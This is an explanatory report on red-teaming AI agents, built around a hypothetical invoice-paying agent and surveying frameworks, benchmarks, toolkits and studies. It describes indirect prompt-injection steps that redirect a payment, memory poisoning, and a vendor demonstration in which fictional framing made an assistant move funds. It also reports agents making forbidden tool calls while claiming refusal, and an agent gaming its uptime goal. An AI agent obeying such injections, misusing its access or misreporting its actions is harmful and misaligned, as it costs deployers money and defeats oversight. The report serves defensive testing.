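# Adversarial testing of AI agents: the frameworks, the skills they demand and what keeps organisations from using them

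## What AI agents are and what it means to test them adversarially

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it use tools to take actions over several steps. A chatbot can explain how to pay an invoice, but an agent with access to a mailbox and a bank account can find the invoice, check it and pay it. Adversarial testing, which most people in the field call red teaming, means trying to make an agent fail, using the methods an attacker would, to find its weaknesses and fix them.

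Official definitions are similar. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The word "discretionary" distinguishes agents from software such as payment systems, which have moved money without human help for decades, but only when a programmer had specified in advance that they should. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from the company that makes the Claude models, makes the same distinction between an agent, which directs its own process and use of tools, and older automation, which follows a fixed script.

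### The parts and the loop

In a hypothetical example, a mid-sized firm receives its supplier invoices by email and uses an agent to process them. The agent reads the emails, looks up the matching purchase orders in the firm's database and pays invoices under 1,000 euros without approval. It sends anything larger to a person in accounts. The firm did not build the model or most of the software, but it is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use, and the agent pays with the firm's money.

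The model can only take in text and produce text. The software around it, called the harness, turns its output into action and supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Tools are the functions the agent can call. The invoice agent has tools for reading the mailbox, querying purchase orders and making payments. Memory is the harness's record of the original request, the tools called and the results. It is needed because, as Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* explains, a model does not by itself retain what happened two steps earlier. Permissions determine which actions the harness will carry out. In Anthropic's products, a user can set each action to always go ahead, wait for approval or never happen.

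(Usage of "harness" wobbles. Anthropic sometimes means only the instructions and guardrails, while Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) includes the loop, the tools and the management of context. The broad sense suits testing better, because a deployer can change all of those things without touching the model.)

The 1,000-euro limit shows why it matters where a rule is set. If the limit appears only in the agent's instructions, the model will usually follow it, but might not. If the payment tool's code enforces the limit, no text the model produces can get a larger payment through. Two firms could describe their invoice agents in identical words even though only one enforces the limit in code.

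The agent works in a loop. The harness combines the instructions, the tool descriptions, the record so far and any new input into one long text. The model continues that text with either a message or a structured request to call a tool, which gives the tool's name and input values. The harness checks the request against the permissions, runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the updated text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops to wait for a person. Processing a single invoice might take four or five passes.

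### How instructions get in with the data

An indirect prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, that the agent may follow as if they came from its user. Against the invoice agent it would go like this:

1. An attacker with no access to the firm's systems emails what looks like an ordinary invoice. Somewhere in the message or its attachment is a passage written for the agent, perhaps in a form that a human reader would never see.
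2. The agent opens the email in the normal course of its work, and the harness copies the contents into the model's input.
3. The model produces its next step from everything in that input. If the passage works, the next step is a call to the payment tool, for 940 euros, to an account the attacker controls.
4. The harness checks the call. The agent has permission to pay, and the sum is below the limit, so the payment goes out.
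5. The agent carries on with the genuine invoices, and nobody in accounts has a reason to look.

When an injection makes an agent take an action the attacker wants, the result is called agent hijacking. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, a NIST centre that has run its own hijacking experiments, traces the problem to an old weakness in computer security, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Current agents generally have to combine the two in one input.

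Older software had the same weakness, which developers have mostly fixed. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Developers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats what a visitor typed as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that there may be no such fix for language models. A model has no separate channels for instructions and data. It only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, mark which passages are data, or try to detect injections. These measures make attacks harder, but they add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying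 technology does not have.

Anthropic shares this pessimistic view, though a commercial developer might be expected to dispute it. The company trains its models to recognise injections, monitors live traffic for attacks and pays outsiders to try to break in, but tells customers that even together these measures do not guarantee protection.

If some injections will always get through, what the agent can do afterwards matters as much as how easily an attacker can fool it. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a program with wide powers that someone with fewer powers tricks into using them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the agent has. The same article cites a rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop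 to that party's level. Applied strictly, the rule would prevent the invoice agent from working as the firm designed it, because the agent acts on strangers' emails and no firm lets strangers make payments.

### Testing words, testing actions and testing software

Most safety testing of language models has examined the text they produce. A tester asks for something harmful and checks whether the model refuses. Testing an agent means checking which tools it called, with what values, and what changed as a result. There is now fairly direct evidence that good behaviour in the first kind of test often doesn't carry over to the second.

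Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models of the time mock tools in settings such as finance and pharmaceuticals, then sent them requests for data they should not touch. They counted how often a model refused the request in its final message after already making the forbidden tool call. All six models did this. When instructed to verify authorisation before every call, the models still did it in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs with improper requests. This contradiction is therefore uncommon, but a test that checks only the final message would count all 219 runs as successes. The wording of the instructions also changed the share of runs without forbidden calls, by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and 57 in the most sensitive.

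Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the gap another way on five smaller, openly available models. They gave each model the same harmful requests in plain chat and again with tools available. Of the requests a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52%, depending on the model, led to a forbidden call once it had tools. The highest rate was for Qwen3-14B, which had refused three quarters of the harmful requests in chat. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, mainly because it rarely used tools. It called one on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

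These percentages may not carry over to a commercial agent. Gupta and colleagues used a bare harness without memory or planning, and their tool versions named specific tools, so the phrasing changed along with the setting. The direction of the result still looks solid.

An agent's words can also conceal harm done on the way to a finished task. The hijacked invoice agent pays the real suppliers too, and its end-of-day summary may describe those payments accurately. In *ActBench*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore judged agents from logs and records of what had changed. They planted attacks, already strengthened by automated search, in otherwise harmless office tasks and reported the attack success rate, here the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker's goal was reached. The rate ranged from 10.1% to 94.4% across 15 models in the same harness, and from 73.7% to 94.4% across six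 harnesses running the same model. Yao and colleagues take this to show that the model matters more than the harness. They may be right, but both ranges have the same maximum, which suggests that the harness comparison used one of the most easily hijacked models, so a good harness may have had little chance to make a difference.

NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* defines penetration testing as trying to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". At the invoice firm, a conventional penetration tester would look for weak passwords, unpatched servers, or a payment system that accepts requests from people who have not logged in. Such flaws generally behave the same way every time, but a generative model may respond differently to the same input. Testers therefore have to repeat their attempts, as Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?* notes.

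The bigger difference is that a hijacking need not involve any broken software. The mailbox received an email, the database ran a query, and the payment tool made a payment that the agent had permission to make. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a case similar to the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and starts changing contracts and approving payments, which the audit logs record as the normal activity of a trusted agent. A good penetration tester might have found the weak tool, but the firm also needs a red team to test whether the agent could then be persuaded to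 misuse its access.

### Where red teaming came from

The term "red teaming" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as the red side. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of "red team" to the 1960s at the latest. The National Security Agency adopted the practice for classified computer systems in the 1980s, and in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" for much the same purpose.

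Red teaming spread to AI later. Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018, but the term reached a wider public only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Within a year, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted a mass exercise against language models.

In computer security, a red team attacks a particular organisation's systems, including its people. In AI, many people came to use the term more narrowly, to mean prompting a model until it produces something it shouldn't. Majumdar and colleagues complain that this tests models and neglects the systems around them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported a similar concern from a workshop of testers and officials, who also agreed that the field had no established best practice. The concern is especially relevant to agents, because much of the danger lies in their tools and permissions. CSET adds that red teaming of any kind can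 prove that a weakness exists but not that a system has none.

### Attackers, users and the agent's own mistakes

An agent can do damage because an outsider hijacked it, because its own user asked it to, or because it made a mistake on its own. An outsider might hijack the invoice agent through a supplier's doctored email. A clerk might tell it to pay a friend's bill of 4,000 euros as five payments of 800. Or the agent might pay the same invoice twice because the supplier sent a reminder.

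People are wrong to treat these as the same problem, because the agent should behave differently in each case. It should ignore the intruder behind a doctored email and keep serving its user, but in the clerk's case it should stop serving its user. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, makes this distinction and tests only misuse, where the question is whether the agent should refuse the goal. The experiments on refusals and tool calls by Cartagena and Teixeira and by Gupta and colleagues also concern harmful requests from users, so they do not measure how well a model resists a hidden instruction in an email.

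An agent can cause harm through its own misjudgement, without any attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they require restarts. Specialists call this specification gaming, where the agent meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. Whether such failures count as security problems depends partly on how one defines security. *Risky-Bench* (2026) classes unintended harm as a safety issue and deliberate attack as a security issue, whereas NIST counts the behaviour of uncompromised models among the security risks of agents.

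Existing frameworks mostly address outsiders and malicious users. A framework is any reusable aid to adversarial testing, such as a written guide, a list of threats, a benchmark (a fixed set of scored test cases), a software toolkit or a testing service. Yao and colleagues surveyed the benchmarks and found that they measure either compliance with harmful requests or failure under attack. There are exceptions. *ASTRA* (2025) singles out ToolEmu, which tests what happens when an honest user's instruction is too vague, as when a request to check a balance ends in a transfer. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) identifies a class of benchmarks that test for risky behaviour during harmless tasks. Still, a firm that worked through the better-known frameworks would learn more about fraudsters than about duplicate payments, though with an invoice agent, duplicates might well be the more common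 loss.

### The six steps of a test

A full test of the invoice agent takes six steps:

1. Scope. The firm writes a threat model, a statement of what it wants to protect, from whom, and by what routes an attacker could reach it. Anyone who can send an email to the invoice address belongs in it.
2. Build. Someone sets up a test environment, an isolated copy of the agent and its surroundings, with made-up suppliers and a payment tool that moves no money.
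3. Attack. Testers try known attacks from published collections, then adaptive ones, which they revise in response to how this particular agent behaves.
4. Bring in outsiders. People who had no part in building the agent try what its builders would not have thought of.
5. Measure. The testers work out how often the attacks succeeded over repeated attempts, and what each success would have cost.
6. Decide. The firm fixes the agent, narrows its powers, accepts the remaining risk or withdraws it. It might, for instance, keep the 1,000-euro limit but require a person's approval for any payment to a new bank account.

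## Which frameworks exist and how widely agents are tested

Many published frameworks can help a firm take its invoice agent through these six steps. They fall into five kinds: written guides and threat lists, benchmarks, software toolkits, competitions and testing services, and certification schemes. Each kind helps with only some of the steps, so a firm could follow one framework fully and still leave most of the test undone.

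### The five kinds of framework

Testers can use written guides and threat lists to learn what could go wrong and to organise their work. OWASP, a non-profit community for software security, publishes lists of the top ten risks for language model applications and for agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, publishes its own guidance. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is more general and divides an organisation's work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) recommends combining ATLAS for attack scenarios, OWASP's list for types of test, and NIST's framework for organising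 the work and the records. That seems sensible, but testers still have to turn a general threat such as prompt injection into a test for their particular agent, such as a doctored invoice that it might act on.

Benchmarks come with their own tasks, attacks and scoring, and usually with a simulated environment. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, lists the eight main benchmarks for agents, seven of which date from 2024. AgentDojo has 97 tasks and 629 injections, InjecAgent has 1,054 cases of indirect prompt injection, and AgentHarm covers 440 harmful behaviours. A benchmark can help the invoice firm choose between models, but it doesn't include the firm's payment tool or its 1,000-euro limit.

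Toolkits such as Promptfoo, garak and PyRIT generate attacks, send them to a target and usually grade the responses. Unlike a benchmark, a toolkit can test a firm's own agent if someone connects the two.

Competitions and testing services are supposed to bring in outside testers. Gray Swan, a security company, runs a public arena where people try to break AI systems, and companies such as Mindgard and Adversa AI sell red teaming as a managed service. But some services look much like toolkits. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), for example, describes the commercial platform Dreadnode as a collection of more than 70 attack strategies and 600 "transforms". A firm that subscribes to such a platform may not get any new people looking at its agent.

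In a certification scheme, an auditor checks an organisation against a standard. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, was the first international standard for managing AI. It covers policies, roles, monitoring and internal audits, and a firm can offer its red-team results as evidence. A certificate shows that the firm has a process for managing AI, but the auditor does not attack the agent, so a certified firm's agent might still pay a fraudulent invoice.

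| Kind of framework | Main examples in late 2026 | Steps of a test it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Written guides and threat lists | OWASP's top ten lists, CSA's guidance, MITRE ATLAS, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Scope; general advice on the other steps |
| Benchmarks | AgentDojo, InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench, AgentHarm | Build, attack and measure, but with the benchmark's own tools and tasks |
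| Software toolkits | Promptfoo, garak, PyRIT, DeepTeam, Tencent's A.I.G | Attack; part of measure |
| Competitions and testing services | Gray Swan's arena, Mindgard, Adversa AI, SPLX, Dreadnode | Attack; bring in outsiders, if people do the testing; part of measure |
| Certification schemes | ISO/IEC 42001 | Part of decide: who is responsible, and what records they keep |

No row in the table provides a safe copy of the firm's own agent. The firm must also make the final decision almost entirely by itself, since only it knows what a wrong payment would cost. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) is more optimistic and describes a field converging on a practical toolkit of controlled benchmarks, more realistic end-to-end frameworks and automated red teaming. All three belong to the middle of a test and help a firm that already knows what it wants to protect.

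### Many tools, uneven depth

There are many frameworks for adversarial testing of AI agents. Agent Security Index compared 16 tools on 9 November 2026, ten of them open source and six commercial. Larger companies are buying them. Promptfoo now belongs to OpenAI, and the security company CrowdStrike agreed in November to buy Dreadnode.

The count of 16 is somewhat generous. It includes AgentDojo, which is a benchmark, and garak, which the comparison recommends for scanning a model. Two of the smaller projects, FuzzyAI and promptmap, have no published releases, and their code had not changed since February. The comparison relies on the projects' own documents and contains no laboratory results, so buyers can't use it to judge which tools work.

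Srivastava and two colleagues at the IT company Infosys searched five academic databases for research behind such tools and kept 4,340 records published from 2022 to 2025. The yearly number rose from 376 in 2022 to 2,043 in 2024, then fell to 1,352 in 2025. These figures are a poor measure of red teaming because the search terms were very broad, including "automated" and "profanity", and many of the papers were about image recognition.

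Their findings on test data are more useful. Only five red-teaming datasets turned up, and all five test what a model writes or knows:

- HarmBench has about 500 harmful behaviours and checks whether a model refuses them.
- JailBench has 10,800 prompts in Chinese that try to get round a model's safety training.
- CySecBench has 12,662 prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks.
- SafetyBench has 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety.
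- S-Eval has more than 220,000 automatically generated prompts in English and Chinese.

That adds up to about 250,000 test cases, but the invoice firm could run them all and still not know whether its agent would pay a stranger.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that testers need to evaluate an agent's whole trajectory, meaning everything it does from the first instruction to the last action. They say the field still needs threat models written for agents, attacks that exploit an agent's memory, and ways to judge plans and intermediate goals as well as final answers. Their account probably makes the field look worse than it is, because their search covered only open-access work and left out the main preprint server, where they acknowledge most of the articles can be found. The search also missed AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two frameworks from 2024 that test actions.

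The evidence on the toolkits is better. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four toolkits (PyRIT, Promptfoo, Dreadnode and DeepTeam) on ten open-source agent applications, including an email agent, a banking assistant and a home automation system. They wrote 46 scenarios, each with a security policy for the attacker to break, and ran each toolkit three times on every scenario. Separate code then checked what the agent had done, regardless of what the toolkit reported.

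PyRIT, Promptfoo and Dreadnode each succeeded in 25.4% of their runs, and DeepTeam in 21.0%. Together, the four broke 18 of the 46 scenarios. PyRIT and Dreadnode each broke 15, so running all four toolkits added only three scenarios to what either achieved alone. None of the four succeeded in any of the 14 scenarios involving the banking assistant, the home automation system and an agent that manages servers.

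One banking scenario closely resembled the invoice agent's situation. The attacker had to plant instructions in an invoice to make the assistant pay the attacker. The toolkits failed in all 12 runs, but Zhou and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that the assistant is safe. When a toolkit had to attack through a document or web page, it got only one injection per attempt, so it couldn't revise an attack that failed. The assistant also ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025 that should be fairly easy to fool. The failures may therefore reflect the toolkits' limits more than the assistant's security, although the application's own controls could have blocked some attacks.

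The experiment also gives an idea of how much work it takes to use a toolkit. Zhou and colleagues had to write an adapter for each toolkit, a procedure for restoring each application after an attack, and a check for each scenario, none of which the toolkits provided. An average run took roughly one to two minutes, but this preparation must have taken far longer.

Attacks that unfold slowly are another gap in testing. Suppose the invoice agent keeps notes on suppliers between days. An attacker's email in March might get it to record a new bank account for a real supplier, and the agent might pay a genuine invoice into that account in May. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorted 116 papers partly by how quickly an attack takes effect, and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions or lie dormant until something triggers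 them. Chu cites an existing attack of the first kind, MINJA, which planted false entries in an agent's memory with a success rate of 98.2%.

The claim about dormant attacks looks too strong, because Chu classes BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for hidden triggers inside models, with the dormant attacks. Chu sorted all the papers without a second person to check the choices. But the gap for attacks across sessions is plausible, since a benchmark that resets its environment after every task can't detect them.

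Many frameworks exist for adversarial testing of AI agents, but the testing largely lacks depth and there is no agreed standard. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* reports that researchers rarely use adaptive attacks, and that this makes their results hard to compare.

### What 157 open-source projects test

Developers don't necessarily use the frameworks that exist. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 agent projects on GitHub, the largest public site for sharing code. They searched for terms such as "AI agent" and "browser agent", and added projects from curated lists and from links between related projects. Each project had to use a language model, contain software that someone could run or install, and let the model act, for instance by running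 commands or editing files. It also needed at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of "likes", as of May 2026. Of the 157 projects, 72 were agents for writing or maintaining software.

Reviewers went through each project's code, documentation, settings and tests and recorded what they found in four layers:

1. Execution surfaces: the places where the agent can act, such as files, web browsers and outside services.
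2. Safeguards: the controls on those actions, such as approval by a person.
3. Testing artifacts: the tests and evaluations that the developers wrote.
4. Risk scenarios: chains of individually ordinary steps that could end in harm, as when a stored password reaches a tool that sends data elsewhere.

Every entry had to point to something in the project's files. An entry for a safeguard meant only that it existed, since the reviewers did not check whether it worked.

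Most projects had safeguards. In 148 of the 157, the model could trigger commands on the host computer. Of those, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation, and 103 had a sandbox, an isolated space that limits the damage a command can do. Of the 155 projects where passwords or other credentials might leak, 99 had measures for managing or hiding them. But the controls were often uneven. A project might require approval for an action requested through one interface and leave another route to the same action less clearly protected.

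The testing figures drop steeply as the tests become more like attacks:

| Type of test in the project's files | Projects (of 157) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Tests of security or safety limits, such as blocking a forbidden website | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or exercises resembling red teaming | 78 | 49.7% |
| Tests with prompt injection or other adversarial input | 8 | 5.1% |

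Most of these developers had built an approval step, and very few had a visible test of whether an attacker could get round it. (Dai and colleagues also give a figure of 97.8% for projects without adversarial tests, but that is a share of the projects they considered affected by the problem, and not of all 157.)

Even the count of eight may be too high. One example from Dai and colleagues is a project whose tests check that instructions are assembled in the right order and that the software rejects suspicious file paths. These tests of the harness are worthwhile, but they don't show whether the model would obey an instruction hidden in a file.

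There is no separate count of projects that test behaviour over several steps. The nearest figure is the 78 projects with evaluations or something like red teaming. Some of these check sequences of actions. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, tests whether the agent chooses the expected series of tools. But the category also includes ordinary benchmarks of how well an agent does its job, so the number of projects that test multi-step behaviour under attack must be well below 78.

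The study's main weakness is that public repositories don't show private testing. A company may have good reasons to keep its attacks private, and a firm that builds on one of these projects may run its own tests elsewhere. The sample also leaves out closed commercial agents, and Dai and colleagues did not measure how often two reviewers working independently would give a file the same label. That matters for the gap between 78 and 8, because both categories include "adversarial" and "red-team" tests and are hard to tell apart. The low figure for visible adversarial testing is still striking in a group of popular projects whose developers had mostly written other kinds of test.

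### What the makers of 30 products disclose

Commercial products need a different method because outsiders usually can't read their code. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects public information on 30 agents available at the end of 2025. The researchers chose these from 95 candidates, selecting general-purpose products that could act with limited supervision, that the public could use without programming, and that were prominent themselves or had a prominent developer. Twelve were chat applications with tools, such as Claude Code, five were browser agents, and 13 were platforms for automating business tasks.

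The researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 products. Eight of these concerned safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the risks evaluated, internal safety results, third-party testing, benchmark performance, bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) and known incidents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields. These accounted for well over half of the gaps in the Index, although fewer than a fifth of its fields concerned safety. The share of safety fields without public information was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications.

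The 135 gaps are not 135 missing tests. A blank under "known incidents" may simply mean that nothing had gone wrong, and a blank under "benchmark performance" may have little to do with safety. The fields about testing itself are more informative:

- For 25 of the 30 products, the developer disclosed no internal safety results.
- The researchers found third-party testing for three products (Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex) and no information about it for 23.
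- Four products had an agent-specific system card, a document in which a developer reports safety evaluations. They were ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

The figure of four depends on counting generously. Elsewhere in the paper, Staufer and colleagues write that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated card. Their entry for Claude Code refers to a section on agentic misuse in the system card for Opus 4.5, the underlying model.

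The Index deliberately excludes tests of a model on its own, so a developer that builds an agent on someone else's model gets no credit for the safety testing done by the model's maker. That seems the right choice, because the models in Gupta and colleagues' experiments often made forbidden tool calls in response to requests they had refused in chat. But an agent with a blank entry may still use a model that has been tested extensively.

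A blank entry may also mean that the company tested its agent privately. The researchers wrote "None found" when they could find no information, and "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded in any way, and four of the 30 gave substantive comments. Even if a company did test its agent privately, a customer deciding whether to trust the agent has no more information than the researchers had.

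Both studies cover Codex but use different evidence. Dai and colleagues looked for tests in its public code, while Staufer and colleagues looked for published documents and found a system card and third-party testing, which a study of the code alone could easily miss.

The Index is also a year old. The conference version, Staufer's *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), appeared in June 2026 and still covers 30 products. No later edition appears to exist, and some of the companies may have published more about their testing since.

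Both studies cover the people who make agents and don't measure what deployers do. An agent such as the invoice firm's, built from a bought model, a company mailbox and a payment system, would not appear in either sample. Staufer and colleagues describe the problem with testing such agents, using the example of HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses assemble their own. HubSpot has security and privacy certifications and has paid for a penetration test, but it has not published the method or the results. It can't foresee everything its customers will do with their agents, and the customers, who are responsible for each agent's guardrails, can't inspect the model.

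## Deciding what to test

The invoice firm has to decide for itself what to test, and the usual way is to write a threat model. A widely repeated example from a security company suggests how a test can mislead when testers skip this step.

### A low score for an agent that could move money

*Beyond Jailbreaks* (March 2026), a Palo Alto Networks blog post, describes two tests of the same financial assistant. Users chat with the assistant to check balances, look up past transactions and get investment advice. Its four tools verify users, check balances, withdraw funds and run database queries.

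In the first test, the company sent the assistant attacks from a generic library. The assistant scored 11 out of 100 for risk, which counts as low, and none of the attacks on its content safety worked. For the second test, a profiling program chatted with the assistant and got it to reveal its tools, its database structure and the three keywords its filter blocked. The company then aimed its attacks at those tools, and the risk score rose to 71. The costliest attack used a film scene to give the assistant fictional authority to rebalance portfolios, and told it to ignore failed balance checks. On the fifth attempt, the assistant reported moving $440,000 across 88 wallets, and the company's logs showed that it had changed balances. Another attack, presented as a forensic investigation, obtained the financial records of three users.

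Later accounts of the example omit some of its context. *Red-Teaming AI Agents*, a blog post on testing methods, attributes the whole 60-point difference to profiling and doesn't mention that Palo Alto Networks built the assistant for internal research. Firstsource's *Stop testing what the agent says. Start testing what the agent does* presents the demonstration as research on an assistant with "production authority". The original adds to the confusion because it also describes the tools and databases as production ones. But if the assistant was a research system, the $440,000 was presumably not customers' money.

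Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the profiler as part of Prisma AIRS. 18 days later, it promoted a new version for agents in *How AI Red Teaming Evolves with the Agentic Attack Surface* (2026). In a similar demonstration in that post, a financial assistant withdrew $900 after the attacker presented the withdrawal as a test. The company doesn't explain how it calculates its risk scores.

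Palo Alto Networks attributes the higher score to "system awareness and persistent adaptive attempts", but the comparison changed both at once, so it's impossible to tell how much came from knowing the tools and how much from trying again after a failure. The generic library's score also understates what it found. About 20% of its prompt injections worked, and 51.9% of its attempts to make the assistant disclose its tools succeeded. A tester who read those results as well as the score might well have noticed the withdrawal tool.

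The example still suggests that attacks written without knowledge of a withdrawal tool are a poor test of whether someone can misuse it. The invoice firm can avoid this mistake without buying a profiler by reading the list of tools in its own harness. It would also have to test attacks that arrive by email. In the demonstration the attacker was the user, who could see each answer and try again, whereas a stranger who emails the invoice agent may never get a reply.

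### A threat model for the invoice agent

The OWASP AI Exchange, a project that publishes advice on AI security, recommends writing the threat model before testing starts. According to its *AI security testing*, testers should list the agent's tools, its data sources, every place where outside input enters, and the trust boundaries, which are the points where material passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. *Red-Teaming AI Agents* adds the agent's credentials, what each one authorises, and every data store the agent reads or writes.

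The firm would start by listing what it wants to protect. Money comes first. The purchase orders also need protection because they show what the firm pays each supplier, which a competitor would like to know. Suppliers' bank details, the agent's notes and the payment log matter because someone who altered them could misdirect payments for months or hide what had happened. The firm also needs the agent to keep working, since stopping it would leave suppliers unpaid.

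The next step is to describe the attackers by what they can do and what they know. A stranger can send an email but probably doesn't know any order numbers. A dishonest supplier, or someone who has broken into a supplier's mailbox, can quote a real order number, so the doctored invoice will match an entry in the database. This attacker is easy to overlook and probably more dangerous than the stranger. A clerk can give the agent instructions directly. Whoever maintains a component, such as the software that reads PDFs, can change what the agent sees.

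The firm then traces every route by which untrusted text can reach the model. Email text and attachments are the obvious ones, but the sender's display name, the file name and any invisible text in a PDF may reach it too. Internal sources can also contain text from outsiders. Staff may paste suppliers' descriptions into the purchase-order database, and the agent may copy text from emails into its notes. The firm should ask who could have written each piece of text, regardless of where it is stored.

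The list of harmful actions should include the values that the agent passes to each tool. For the payment tool, these are the payee, the amount and usually a short reference that the recipient can read. An attacker could get the agent to pay them one cent and copy another supplier's prices into the reference. Looking up a purchase order is harmless unless the agent can send what it finds to an outsider, and the payment reference lets it do so. Even passing a large invoice to a person in accounts can do harm, because the agent writes the accompanying message and an attacker might get it to recommend approval.

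The last part is to pair each route with each action. Six routes (email text, attachments, database entries, notes, tool results and staff instructions) and four actions (paying, looking up orders, messaging accounts and writing notes) give 24 combinations, some of which the firm can dismiss quickly. For the others, it should write down the barrier between the route and the action, and whether that barrier is code, a person or the model's own judgement.

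One path an attacker could use runs from a supplier's email to a payment. The agent matches the invoice to an order, and the amount is below the limit. If the payment tool's code accepts only bank accounts that the firm has on file, an injection can't send money to any other account, and the firm should ask how new accounts are added. If the model checks the account instead, the only safeguard is the model itself, which the attacker is trying to fool.

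*Red-Teaming AI Agents* ranks the results by multiplying the possible damage by how easily an attacker could cause it and how hard it would be to detect. The OWASP AI Exchange considers how much the agent can do by itself, whether the effect lasts from one session to the next, whether it can spread to other agents and whether anyone can undo it. Neither method provides numbers for a particular firm, so a score from the first is a guess based on three other guesses, but the questions are still good. The OWASP AI Exchange also warns against dismissing a severe outcome just because it is rare in tests.

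Suppose that the agent keeps notes and that the payment tool accepts any bank account. A reasonable ranking of attacker goals would then be:

1. Have a payment of less than 1,000 euros sent to the attacker's account. Any supplier could attempt this, no person checks the payment, and the firm may not get the money back. One payment of 940 euros on each of 20 working days would come to 18,800 euros.
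2. Replace a real supplier's bank account in the agent's notes. This is harder, but it lasts, and the firm might find out only when the supplier complains.
3. Use the agent's message to persuade someone in accounts to approve a large payment. This could cause the biggest single loss, but a person has a chance to stop it.
4. Get round the limit by splitting a large bill into small ones. A clerk could do this, and so could a supplier who sends several invoices.
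5. Extract prices or bank details through payment references or messages.

The ranking depends on how the agent works, so the firm should revisit it after every significant change. If the payment tool started rejecting unknown accounts, for instance, the third goal might move to the top. The agent's own mistakes, such as duplicate payments, need a separate list.

### What the written guides supply

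The published guides can't produce this ranking, but a firm can use them to check for threats it has missed. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), which the two organisations produced together, as the main method for red teaming agents. The guide came out in May 2025 and divides the threats into 12 categories with 86 numbered subsections. Most subsections list things to check and steps for checking them, and some include example prompts. Applied to the invoice agent, the categories raise questions like these:

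| Category in the CSA guide | A question about the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Authorisation and control hijacking | Can someone without permission send commands to the agent? |
| Checker out of the loop | Does every invoice over the limit reach a person? |
| Critical system interaction | Does the payment system reject unsafe requests from the agent? |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | Can a doctored invoice change what the agent is trying to do? |
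| Hallucination exploitation | Does the agent invent an order number when an invoice lacks one? |
| Impact chain and blast radius | What else could an attacker reach through the agent? |
| Knowledge base poisoning | Can an outsider get false information into the purchase orders? |
| Memory and context manipulation | Can an email plant a false bank account in the agent's notes? |
| Multi-agent exploitation | None, since the agent works alone |
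| Resource and service exhaustion | Would thousands of fake invoices stop it working? |
| Supply chain and dependency attacks | Could someone tamper with the software that reads PDFs? |
| Untraceability | Can the firm tell from the logs which email led to a payment? |

The first goal in the firm's ranking belongs mainly to the fourth category and the second to the eighth. The table also includes a flood of fake invoices, a threat missing from the firm's ranking. But the categories aren't ranked for any particular agent, and a firm that gave all 86 subsections equal effort would spend much of its time on threats that hardly concern it.

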